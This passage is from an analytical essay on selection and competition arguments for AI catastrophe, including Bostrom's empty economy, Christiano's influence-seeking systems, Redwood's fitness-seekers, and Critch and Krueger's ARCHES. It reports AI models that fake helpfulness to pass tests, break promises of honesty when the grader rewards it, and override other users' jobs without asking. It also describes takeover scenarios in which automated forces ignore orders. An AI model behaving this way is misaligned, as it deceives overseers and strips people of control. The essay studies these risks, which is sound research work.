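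7. Therefore, competition will eventually produce a rich economy with nobody in it to enjoy the wealth.

Bostrom claimed only that we have no good grounds for ruling this out. He conceded that premise 4 might be false, because a mathematics module might need so much tailoring to a particular language module that human-sized bundles of modules would remain the most efficient. Economists explain the size of firms similarly, arguing that a company does for itself what would be too much trouble to buy.

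Premise 5 is the weakest. Selection would remove consciousness only if it used resources and an unconscious process could do the same work with fewer. If consciousness uses resources but is useful, selection may preserve it, as it preserves eyes. Selection does not act on a useless trait that uses no resources, though engineers might still lose consciousness by accident when they redesigned a mind.

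The evidence from biology is inconclusive. Conscious animals evolved, which suggests that consciousness is useful or accompanies something useful, at least in brains. Bostrom replies that evolution had to work with neurons. Brains cannot copy a module at will or send large amounts of data directly to one another, so the best design for a brain may not be the best design for software.

Bostrom also has to assume that the whole assembly of modules lacks consciousness. He compares it to a corporation, which contains conscious people but presumably feels nothing itself. A brain is an equally good comparison, and it suggests that the whole could be conscious. As far as anyone knows, the part of a brain that does arithmetic is not conscious by itself, yet the parts together make up a person. Modules with very fast connections might be more like a brain than a company.

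AI systems that were not copied from a brain may never have been conscious, in which case competition could not remove their consciousness. Whether an economy of such systems would lack consciousness therefore depends on whether each system is conscious to begin with, as well as on which ones spread.

Bostrom's scenario of endless work needs only a much weaker assumption, that love, games and art take up time or resources that a rival would spend on production. Someone who rejects premise 5 therefore still has to answer a selection argument, though one that leads to a joyless world rather than an empty one.

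### "Evolution is not necessarily up"

Bostrom thought that evolution's record of producing minds, music and science was weak evidence of future progress. If life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, before anyone there could think about the matter, the few surviving thinkers would still look back on a history of steady progress. And even if progress on Earth was inevitable in the past, it might stop under new conditions.

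Art and play might also survive as displays, like a peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can sustain. Bostrom doubted this too. Much animal display serves to attract mates, and software can reproduce without mates. Auditors could inspect a mind directly and certify its qualities using fewer resources than a display would. Some displays also have little value in themselves, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth.

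A participant in the reading group pointed out that accountants could already certify a man's wealth to the women he hopes to attract, yet men still buy expensive clothes and cars. Others suggested that the first man to produce a certificate would look strange, and that expensive tastes show culture as well as money. Evidently, people can keep using expensive displays even when a cheaper substitute is available. It is harder to guess how long such displays would last among minds that pass through many generations in a year.

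### From many competitors to one

The chapter ends with the possibility that a multipolar world would later become a singleton. A second breakthrough, from emulations to something more capable, might give one group a decisive lead. Groups of copies might also grow much larger than ordinary firms. Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that selection would favour groups of related emulations whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group would have less need to watch its members for cheating. Selection could therefore produce a singleton, which would end the competition.

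A reader commenting on *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* suggested that the book concentrated on singletons partly because multipolar worlds might become unipolar within decades or centuries, and partly because singletons are easier to analyse. If multipolar worlds do become unipolar, the outsourcing argument holds only if competition lasts long enough to remove consciousness or leisure before a singleton forms.

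### The Disneyland image and "Moloch"

The 2004 essay described a rich, sophisticated and "uninhabited" society that benefited nobody. Ten years later Bostrom used almost the same passage in the book and added the image of a "Disneyland with no children", which became better known than the argument about modules.

Alexander (2014) quoted the passage at the climax of *Meditations on Moloch*, a long essay about competition published on 30 July. Moloch, a god who demands child sacrifice, stands for what he called multipolar traps. In such a trap, people compete for one thing, and some find they can get more of it by giving up something else they value. They win, and the rest must copy them or disappear. Everyone ends up about as well placed against their rivals as before, but without the thing they gave up. Spare resources, physical limits and agreements among people have limited how much is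 lost this way, but Alexander feared that technology would weaken these protections, with consciousness the last thing left to sacrifice.

Alexander's traps mix selection with races in which frightened competitors change their own behaviour. The difference matters for the objection in *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* that Alexander was too pessimistic because he seemed to assume people are completely selfish. It argues that if people were only 95% selfish, they would have enough goodwill for decency to win. That may be true of a fixed group of people deciding whether to cooperate. But if cheats also multiply faster than everyone else, goodwill will last only if the people who have it remove the cheats' advantage by punishing cheating.

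Alexander's remedy was a "Gardener", an entity powerful enough to protect human values from competition, and he hoped that people would build a superintelligence to do the job. The Gardener is a singleton in Bostrom's sense, so someone who accepted the whole selection argument in 2014 had a reason to work on the goals of a single AI. That may help to explain why the argument produced so little research on worlds with many AIs. A writer at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute did say in *Moloch*, a forum post recommending Alexander's essay, that the institute might do some research on the idea.

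Alexander used a similar image again in the Slate Star Codex post on the ascended economy, where he compared an economy without people to a strategy game in which players mine resources to build weapons. By 2022 the Disneyland image was also being used apart from the argument about competition. Raemon (2022), in *Takeoff & Takeover*, used a reworded version of the passage to introduce a collection of LessWrong essays, including a forecast of when advanced AI would arrive and a comparison of AI takeover with the conquests of Cortés and Pizarro. A reader's familiarity with the image is therefore poor evidence that they knew the selection argument behind it.

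### Whether many AIs are safer than one

Some years after Bostrom's book, the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein argued in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, that humans would probably be safer with many superintelligences than with one. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome, but if many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. Humans might also keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do in international politics.

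How much this helps depends on how many allies humans need. The table assumes each AI's values are an independent draw with a 10% chance of success.

| Share of AIs that must be aligned for humans to be safe | Chance with 1 AI | With 20 AIs | With 100 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 61% | 55% |
| 25% | 10% | 4% | under 0.01% |

Having many AIs is much safer than having one if humans need only a few allies among them, but humans would be better off with a single AI if they need a quarter of the many as allies. It is also optimistic to assume that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. A hundred AIs that share training methods, or are copies of a single model, may all be aligned or all be misaligned, in which case having many offers little protection.

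Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that humans could become casualties of long wars between AIs, and that if such wars were likely enough, a single gamble might be safer. They also doubt that a multipolar outcome will arise by itself. In their simplest model, the leading AI attacks as soon as it can, and it wins if its attack takes less time than the second AI's lag plus the time that AI needs to prepare a defence. With a lag of 15 days and a defence that takes 10, an attack that takes 30 days fails. But if the lag is measured in months and attacks take days, one illustrative set of probabilities gives at least a 92% chance of a single winner.

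In 2004, Bostrom had expected that in a war over resources, eudaemonic agents and their competitors would form mixed alliances instead of fighting on opposite sides. Advanced minds might be able to prove permanent loyalty by letting others scan them, and some eudaemonic agents could bargain their way into the winning alliance and be safe for good. However, an alliance that nobody could leave or challenge would be a singleton, and it would have formed through a war. Ordinary humans would also have less to bargain with than eudaemonic uploads, because they would be less productive and could not let others inspect their minds as easily.

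*Multipolar AI is Underrated* proposes that AI agents and humans cooperate through shared institutions and norms, and acknowledges that the spread of dangerous technology would be a risk. If those institutions could enforce their rules on everyone, they would also meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton, so some of the disagreement is about terminology.

The thought experiment assumes that a tenth of the AIs are aligned and that this share stays the same, but Bostrom's argument gives a reason to expect it to fall, because an AI that spends resources on human welfare has less left for growth. If the unaligned AIs multiplied 1.2 times as fast as the aligned ones, the same advantage the corner-cutters had in the earlier example, the aligned share would drop from 10% to under 2% in ten rounds. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), which opens a planned series on whether human values could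 survive among many AIs, says the answer depends on how well alignment succeeds. On Bostrom's argument, successful alignment would also have to produce AIs that can protect human interests without falling behind.

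## Christiano's story of influence-seeking systems, 2019

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) considered what would happen if people failed at intent alignment, which means building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. He argued that selection can begin while developers are still training their systems, earlier than in Hanson's and Bostrom's scenarios, where it begins once software minds can copy themselves and compete for work. He wrote that training, like "competitive economies or natural ecosystems", can produce "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence.

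Christiano doubted the usual picture of one malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone. In his story, companies and governments give ordinary jobs to many AI systems and lose control of them in two ways. He called Part I "going out with a whimper" and Part II "going out with a bang", and a later survey of researchers listed the two as separate answer options. Bostrom had used the same two words in 2002, but in his account evolution led to the whimper, while Christiano's selection argument leads to the bang. Both men took the words from a line by T. S. Eliot, so the shared words are weak evidence that one took the idea from the other.

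### Part I: getting what people can measure

A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano saw the same gap between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported satisfaction and helping them live well. In each case the measurable goal is already easier to pursue, and machine learning widens the gap because it can search through far more strategies than people can.

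Over time, the measures stop tracking what people wanted from them. Companies that pursue profit end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces lower the number of complaints by suppressing them. Investors who want to use their wealth to change the world are surrounded by advisers who merely persuade them that they have.

At first, people notice some of these failures and improve the measures or ban particular abuses. As the systems grow more complicated, fixing the failures becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people leave it to another round of trial and error with its own measurable goal. Human judgement slowly loses influence over where society is going. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, since many people really will be getting richer.

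A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily, much like Bostrom's country that taxes outsourcing while its rivals do not. This is the only place in Part I where competition removes those who resist. The rest of Part I describes problems caused by bad metrics. A world government with no rivals would have the same problems if it judged its AI systems by the number of complaints it received.

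One commenter on the post expected people to solve Part I by default, because they could use AI to improve their own reasoning, an approach Christiano himself was promoting. But help with reasoning is hard to measure because, as Christiano had pointed out, making someone feel less uncertain is different from increasing what they know.

### Part II: policies that seek influence

In machine learning, a policy is the procedure a system uses to choose its actions. Training tries a huge number of policies, then keeps and refines those that score well. Christiano argued that once systems understand the world in detail, training will come across some policies that seek influence. These would also score well, because developers deploy systems that do well in training, and deployed systems have more influence than discarded ones.

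Christiano did not know how often influence-seeking systems would arise. One reason to expect them often is that influence is useful for many goals, while few goals match the one a system's developers intended. A system with the goal of proving theorems and one with the goal of making money would both benefit from more computers and fewer restrictions.

On the other hand, training changes policies gradually. A system may learn to do roughly the right thing while it is still too simple to pursue influence competently, and further training may build on that good start. Christiano was unsure that this protection would last. If a system becomes sophisticated before it perfectly understands the intended goal, a slight increase in influence-seeking would improve its score as much as a slight correction to its goal. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thought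 it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

Another commenter raised an apparent counterexample, a video of an AI system that had learned to collect power-ups in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. To collect as many power-ups as possible, it could have raced properly, won its developers' trust and persuaded them to leave the game running. One reply is that the system had no information about its developers. The commenter doubted that such information would have changed its behaviour, but Christiano's argument only covers systems that understand their situation, and no such system existed in 2019.

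Influence-seekers that survive training are hard to remove. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. For example, developers might start with 1,000 candidate systems, of which 100 seek influence and 900 honestly try to help. In each round, they test all the systems, discard those that fail and copy the rest until there are 1,000 again. The honest systems make mistakes, so they pass 90% of the time.

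| Chance that an influence-seeker passes | Influence-seekers' share after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |
| 80% | 3.3% | 0.03% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 99% | 22% | 93% |

The same test that removes clumsy influence-seekers also selects for skilful ones. An influence-seeker focuses on the test itself, so it can pass more often than an honest system focused on the task.

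Christiano used the term "immune systems" for attempts to suppress influence-seeking. He thought they would work only while the suppressor understood more than the influence-seeker. Once AI systems were more sophisticated than people, people would have to automate the suppression, and the automated suppressors would be under the same pressure towards influence-seeking as the systems they watched.

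### The correlated failure

For a long time, influence-seekers gain most by being useful and looking harmless. They sell services, give sensible advice and make money for their owners. Now and then one misbehaves openly, as when an automated company disappears with the money. People fix these small failures, and if they do it well, they may never get the medium-sized warning that would have justified expensive precautions.

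Eventually society depends so heavily on automated systems that it could not recover if many of them failed together. At that point, an influence-seeker may gain more from controlling what is left after a catastrophe than from cooperating with existing institutions. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster makes a few systems misbehave, which disturbs others, and the failures spread. Christiano also described a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

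A commenter objected that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose, so they would have reason to police one another. The commenter said that all the world's leaders could launch coups on the same day, but that this didn't make it likely. Someone else replied that many Chinese military commanders had become warlords in the same period without much coordination. The commenter thought that a group of systems would struggle to cause a catastrophe against opposition if each had only a company's power, but could do so fairly easily if each had a country's.

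The selection argument can explain why influence-seekers become common, but not why they would all turn against people at about the same time. To explain the timing, Christiano relies on failures spreading from a few systems to many, and on influence-seekers expecting to gain more from the aftermath than from continuing to cooperate.

### Selection in training and in the economy

Christiano wrote that the concern does not depend on the details of machine learning. It applies whether the sophisticated reasoning happens within a single computer or across an economy of interacting agents. The trial and error can be gradient descent, which automatically adjusts a network's weights, or engineers trying to design a better automated company. He did not use Lewontin's terms, but each of Lewontin's conditions has a counterpart in both cases.

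| Part of the argument | In training | In the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Policies that training tries out | AI systems and automated companies |
| Variation | Policies with different aims | Designs with different aims |
| What carries over | The weights that the last update left | Designs that firms keep and adapt |
| Advantage | Good scores | Money, responsibility and trust |
| Why correction fails | Tests measure behaviour, which an influence-seeker can fake | Automated overseers face the same pressure |

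Selection describes training less closely. A training run usually adjusts one set of weights repeatedly rather than keeping many separate policies and discarding the losers, so the competing variants belong to a single system, as in the arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues. Half of Christiano's argument is therefore about selection within one system. He accepted this, and wrote that if progress were fast enough, the same basic problems would occur within an AI laboratory rather than across the world.

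His setting is therefore multipolar, but his selection argument does not depend on that. In his view, many interacting systems just give influence-seekers more opportunities. In 2021 he and Critch discussed a different question, whether competition could be disastrous even among systems that each do what their operators want.

Christiano also wrote that none of the post's concerns were new. He described Part II as an example of "optimization daemons", processes that arise inside a search and pursue their own goals. He did not name Hanson or Bostrom. A complete selection argument about AI was therefore in print more than three years before ChatGPT. Christiano considered the argument old, but the earlier concern he cited was about what happens inside a single system.

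### What readers took from the story

Dylan Matthews soon wrote about the post for the news site Vox and explained influence as sway over people. On his reading, a start-up has to influence investors and engineers, and so machine learning would produce programs that are extremely good at influencing people. A commenter on the Alignment Forum objected that Matthews had mistaken the source of the problem. Systems that try to increase in power and numbers tend to do so, so selection favours them unless people weed them out. Living things are adapted to survive and expand for the same reason.

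Christiano agreed that Vox had made this mistake and said he should probably change the word "influence", since he meant it to include control of the military. In Vox, Matthews had replaced the selection argument with a story about persuasive machines, so people who knew the post only through Vox could have come across the argument in 2023 and thought it was new.

The same commenter complained that Christiano's wording let readers imagine a future in which no AI ever takes control by force. Christiano replied that robot armies were an important aspect of Part II and that a takeover would follow soon after things went wrong, perhaps in about a year. He had focused on Part I because it covers the last period in which people could still act, even if that period is short. He added that in his median outcome people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

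Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to the forum, worried that a vivid story about one risk would lead readers to think it was the main or only one. Dai listed others that the post left out or played down: propaganda that drives everyone insane, groups that settle space and build terrible utopias, AIs that lock in a mistaken version of human values, and the sudden takeover that Christiano had set aside. In a further scenario, AI-run companies could merge far more easily than human ones because AIs can become copies of each other. A country that let its whole economy merge would gain an advantage over countries that forbade it, and eventually one AI would be strong enough to turn on everybody. Competition among states would then produce a single system, as Shulman had suggested competition among emulations might.

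Christiano thought merging and sudden takeover could make his scenario worse. He considered the rest separate problems that would remain even if intent alignment succeeded, though aligned AI might help people deal with them.

### What training selects for, according to work from 2026

By 2026 researchers had models that reasoned about their own training, so they could test parts of Part II. They also had more precise terms for discussing it. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts possible motives by their place in a causal chain: an action earns reward, the reward strengthens the habits behind the action, and those habits shape what the model does after deployment.

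A "reward-seeker" wants the reward for its current task. An "influence-seeker" wants its own habits to shape the deployed model, and will give up reward if that helps it stay. Redwood Research calls both "fitness-seekers". A "schemer" has a longer-term goal, such as power decades from now, and tries to get selected only as a means to it. Christiano's influence-seeking policies include both influence-seekers and schemers.

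The case for schemers is weaker than the case for influence-seekers in one respect. A schemer has to keep reasoning along the lines of "do well now, because it serves my real goal". If training never uses that reasoning, it may disappear and leave a system that simply wants to do well. Redwood Research notes that an influence-seeker's readiness to give up reward might disappear for the same reason, although developers who reject models that look suspicious would be selecting for that readiness.

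Developers could expose a reward-seeker with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer a model full control of its weights and training inside an isolated container. A reward-seeker that trusted the offer would set its reward to the maximum. An influence-seeker would not do this, because it would expect the developers to replace it. Developers who keep rejecting models that fail such tests could therefore end up with influence-seekers or schemers, and Redwood Research thinks that a race between companies would push them to take the risk. The essay makes Christiano's warning about systems that seem nice more precise by specifying motives and tests, but it reports no experiments to support the argument.

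Researchers have measured reward-seeking more directly than any other motive. When a model's grader, the automated process that scores its answers, rewards the behaviour its developers intend, a model that seeks reward behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intend. This makes the two motives hard to tell apart from outside. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader.

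Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI generated thousands of artificial memos, news articles and papers. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader wants one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the copies' behavior then differs in the direction of the grader's supposed wishes, the model is siding with the grader. The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it identified the right party each time.

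They then applied it to versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but had to break the promise to complete a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
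|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so telling it that the grader valued task completion did not make it dishonest. It became mostly honest when told that the grader valued honesty, which suggests that its good behaviour depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

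Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend for harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points.

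These results support an important step in Part II, because training for capabilities strengthened a tendency that developers had not asked for and that ordinary scores would not have revealed. But the method cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to gain influence later, and only the latter would fit Christiano's description.

The effect also does not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. This counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning will turn a model into a reward-seeker, but it does not overturn the o3 result, because Olmo and o3 differ in many ways.

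### Why the variety of training may matter

The variety of tasks in training may be one reason for such differences. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training using the same amount of computing power favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

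To see why, suppose a training run makes 24 updates, and each update doubles the weight of every habit that earned a reward in it. Each environment has a trick that works only there. Guessing what the grader wants works everywhere, but starts out a million times rarer than each trick. With one environment, the trick and the guessing both double 24 times, so guessing stays a million times rarer. With the updates split evenly among 12 environments, each trick doubles only twice, while guessing still doubles 24 times and ends up about four times as common as any one trick.

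*Physics of RL*, an essay built on a toy mathematical model, reaches the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate after training if training is diverse enough. Christiano could not say how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. If the toy models are right, such policies need not be common at the start. However, seeking reward helps with every training task, while seeking influence in the years after deployment helps only if it leads to the same behaviour.

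A trait also has to appear before training can strengthen it. Soubki and colleagues ran a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Although reward depended only on an answer's quality, traits became more common if good answers tended to share them and rarer if bad answers did, but a trait that no answer displayed could not spread.

They suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows an unwanted trait. This can work only for traits the scorer recognises.

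### From one model to many copies

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* also gives new support to Part I. It cites Christiano on the problem and warns of "Potemkin work", which does well only in ways that people can check. Developers can check AI capabilities research fairly easily by running experiments and seeing whether scores go up, but safety research and strategy are harder to check. An AI that works only for the score might therefore speed up AI development more than it helps people control AI.

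The same essay gives a reason to doubt the correlated failure. Each copy of a reward-seeking model pursues its own reward, not that of other copies, and would report another copy's misbehaviour if that increased its own reward. Such copies are therefore less likely to join a coordinated revolt than copies that all pursue the same future outcome. This argument applies less clearly to influence-seekers, because a copy might hide another's misbehaviour to keep developers from withdrawing the whole model.

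Redwood Research does not expect motives to stay fixed after deployment, though. One copy might adopt an ambitious goal while working on an ambitious task, then pass it to other copies through shared memory or further training. The goal might need to arise only once. In Lewontin's terms, the population would then consist of running copies, which would inherit traits through memory. The essay's example is a period when Grok, xAI's chatbot, often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X. That trait spread after deployment, but it was a persona rather than a bid for influence.

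## Critch and Krueger on many people delegating to many systems, 2020

Christiano worried about AI systems that seek influence their operators never meant to give them. A year later, Andrew Critch, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and David Krueger, then at the Mila research institute in Montreal, described a danger that could remain even if every system served its own operator well. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examined how each of 29 areas of technical AI research might raise or lower the chance of human extinction.

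Critch and Krueger described the relation between people and AI as people delegating tasks to machines, which let them avoid assuming that AI systems have beliefs or goals. They sorted the research by how many people and how many systems it involves, naming the people first. A "single" stakeholder can be an institution, as long as its members agree well enough to act as one person.

| Class | Example | Research directions |
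|---|---|---|
| Single/single | A doctor with one diagnostic system | 12 |
| Single/multi | A company with a fleet of delivery robots | 8 |
| Multi/single | A committee that runs one power-grid system | 5 |
| Multi/multi | Many passengers, each in a different self-driving car | 4 |

Methods that work for one AI system may fail for many. A hospital can manage if one doctor takes a sick day, but not if all of them do. Similarly, a shutdown procedure that is safe for one AI system may be unsafe when a thousand systems use it at once.

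Critch and Krueger thought multi/multi delegation needed attention early, but only four of their research directions fall under it. The count somewhat understates their interest, because they listed any direction that would help with several classes of delegation under the simplest one. The count also reflects the field in 2020. Four of the five earlier research agendas they reviewed did not directly address AI systems that serve several stakeholders.

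### Prepotence

Critch and Krueger called an AI system "prepotent" if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of humans could then stop or reverse the change, even if everyone alive agreed to try. They chose this definition so that their case would not depend on superintelligence, which Bostrom had defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

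A system could be prepotent without being good at everything. A virus can kill a far more intelligent host by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, and AI systems that multiplied and consumed resources quickly enough could similarly overwhelm civilisation. Other systems might outdo the world's scientists and engineers, or persuade whole nations to give up control of their resources.

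Critch and Krueger use "AI system" to mean any collection of automated decision-making units, whether the units cooperate or compete. An economy of rival companies can therefore be prepotent even if no single company is.

Critch and Krueger argue that a prepotent system would probably kill everyone if nobody had tried to make it safe, although prepotence does not by definition mean extinction. They call this the human fragility argument. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines already work under the ocean and on Mars. Most large changes to the planet would remove something people need.

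Critch and Krueger compare such a system to an arbitrarily chosen planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. But developers do not choose AI systems arbitrarily. Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much coordinated effort goes into safety, but don't estimate how much would be enough.

The definition also excludes some familiar multipolar problems. If people could end a reckless race by all agreeing to stop, but don't trust one another enough to agree, the systems in that race are not yet prepotent. Critch and Krueger treat such a race as making prepotent AI more likely.

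### How solving the simple case can cause trouble

Critch and Krueger's multiplicity thesis is that soon after single/single delegation (one person delegating to one AI system) works, multi/multi delegation (many people delegating to many systems) is likely to follow. Suppose a laboratory learns to build a powerful system that reliably does what one person wants. Outsiders will want some control over it, and the builders may disagree about how to use it, so one stakeholder becomes many. The number of systems will also grow, because the laboratory can make money by selling copies and rivals who see what the system can do will try to build their own.

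The designers may have tested the system only with its own user, not with the other systems and users it will now interact with. Critch and Krueger give the example of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing investors' trading algorithms caused one of the most dramatic falls in the history of financial markets.

Research on single/single delegation helps with multi/multi delegation because the knowledge carries over, but it can still leave the world less prepared. In an invented example, single/single methods will be ready in five years and multi/multi methods in ten. A breakthrough then shortens these times to two years and nine. Both arrive sooner, but the period in which companies sell powerful systems that nobody knows how to manage together grows from five years to seven.

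Critch and Krueger wanted multi/multi research to keep pace with single/single research, not replace it. They wrote that if researchers cannot make one system serve one person, more complicated arrangements are very unlikely to go well.

Critch and Krueger give historical examples for and against the hope that people will coordinate by ordinary political means once the systems exist. In favor, they cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Countries signed it in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the problem, which is fast for a treaty but more than twice the time that has passed since Critch and Krueger wrote. Against, they cite the First World War, when generals had not yet learned how to fight with or against the weapons of the previous decades. They make no forecast and argue only that it would be wise to prepare before the need becomes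 urgent.

### Two experiments with teams of agents

By 2026 researchers could test part of this argument on working systems. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave a group of users either one shared AI agent or an agent each, in effect comparing multi/single with multi/multi delegation. In each of 77 scenarios, the users competed for something limited: a computing budget, appointments at a full clinic, a place in a queue for merging code, or a say in a group order or booking. They chose requests that current models could handle individually, so that any gap between the two setups would come from poor coordination.

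The table gives results for two of the five models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In the "own agents" columns, the agents could message one another. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time and whose displaced patient got a new one. The other figures are the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value.

| Task | Opus 5, shared agent | Opus 5, own agents | Sonnet 5, shared agent | Sonnet 5, own agents |
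|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. A shared agent honoured it about twice as often as a team did.

When four Sonnet 5 agents shared a computing budget, 66% of them took any action, but when sixteen shared one, only 10% did. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so the group's total score can hide harm to individual users.

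More communication did not reliably help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message each other, succeeding 81% of the time compared with 69.5% in comparable runs with messaging, although they could still read shared patient notes. In the group bookings, someone nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the final order, but that agent had the message by the time it ordered in only 47–67% of cases.

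In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied single/multi delegation. They asked either one agent or a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and even a perfect choice of 27 to treat would have cost $1,445 per patient.

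Teams gave up more than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's software caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. But in a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. An operator therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent or from tests of the same team on another task.

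Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, or fix it if they noticed. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models. After the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to four points and was no longer statistically significant.

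This statistical adjustment cannot by itself show that the behaviours caused the gap. Changing who is responsible gives better evidence. When the manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, the team's score rose by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification brought the total gain to 32 points. The explanation had weaker support for the recommender, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

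Both studies support the claim that good behaviour towards one user does not automatically carry over to a group, but they also show that the damage can often be repaired. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on information from other callers and to finish the booking before ending the call. With no one in charge, success with Opus 5 rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the shared agent's 84.3%.

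Someone still had to write those instructions and give them to every agent. A software firm can do that for its own agents, but nobody has that authority over agents that belong to competing companies. The experiments also didn't test selection, because every run started afresh and successful agents couldn't pass their behavior on to the next run.

### Economic displacement, step by step

In a 2020 interview for the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Critch named harmful side effects from many competing AI systems and stakeholders as the most likely source of existential risk. The clearest case in ARCHES is what Critch and Krueger label risk type 2b, the economic displacement of humans. It goes through these steps:

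1. Idealistic founders set up companies that run themselves, hoping to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more efficient or more transparent.
2. These autonomous companies outcompete human institutions and replace them.
3. Some move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply the others with raw materials.
4. Together, they can maintain and expand an economy without any people in it.
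5. People no longer have anything this economy needs, so they cannot influence it by refusing to trade.
6. The economy is now prepotent, and its use of resources or its waste makes the Earth uninhabitable.

Nobody in this story intends the result. Each founder is responsible for one company, and nobody is responsible for the whole economy, so nobody does the safety work it would need. The programmers in the sepsis experiment had a similar problem, but their manager could give the job to one of them.

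Critch and Krueger don't explain why the companies would stop serving people between step 2 and step 4. Alexander had found the same gap in his ascended economy. Critch and Krueger explain where the raw materials come from, but not what happens to the human owners. If people kept their shares, as in Hanson's scenario, they could spend the income on clean air and farmland.

Step 6 does not follow directly from step 5 either, because people who have nothing to sell may still have courts, taxes and armies. Critch and Krueger's scenario begins after autonomous companies have replaced all human institutions, which would include governments, but a government does not go bankrupt by losing customers to a cheaper rival. Bostrom's argument about rival countries could help explain how governments are replaced, but the scenario would then depend on competition among states as well as firms.

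Critch and Krueger see one way people might escape this outcome, which is for the leading companies to coordinate to protect the environment and give people something like social assistance, for reasons unrelated to what people produce. Rather than rely on this, they recommend ways of coordinating that would keep humans, and AI systems aligned with humans, economically relevant.

### Competition without inheritance

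Type 2b clearly has two of Lewontin's three conditions. Companies differ in how much they rely on people, and the ones that rely on them least outcompete the rest. Critch and Krueger do not discuss the third condition, retention, which is what a successful company passes on to later ones.

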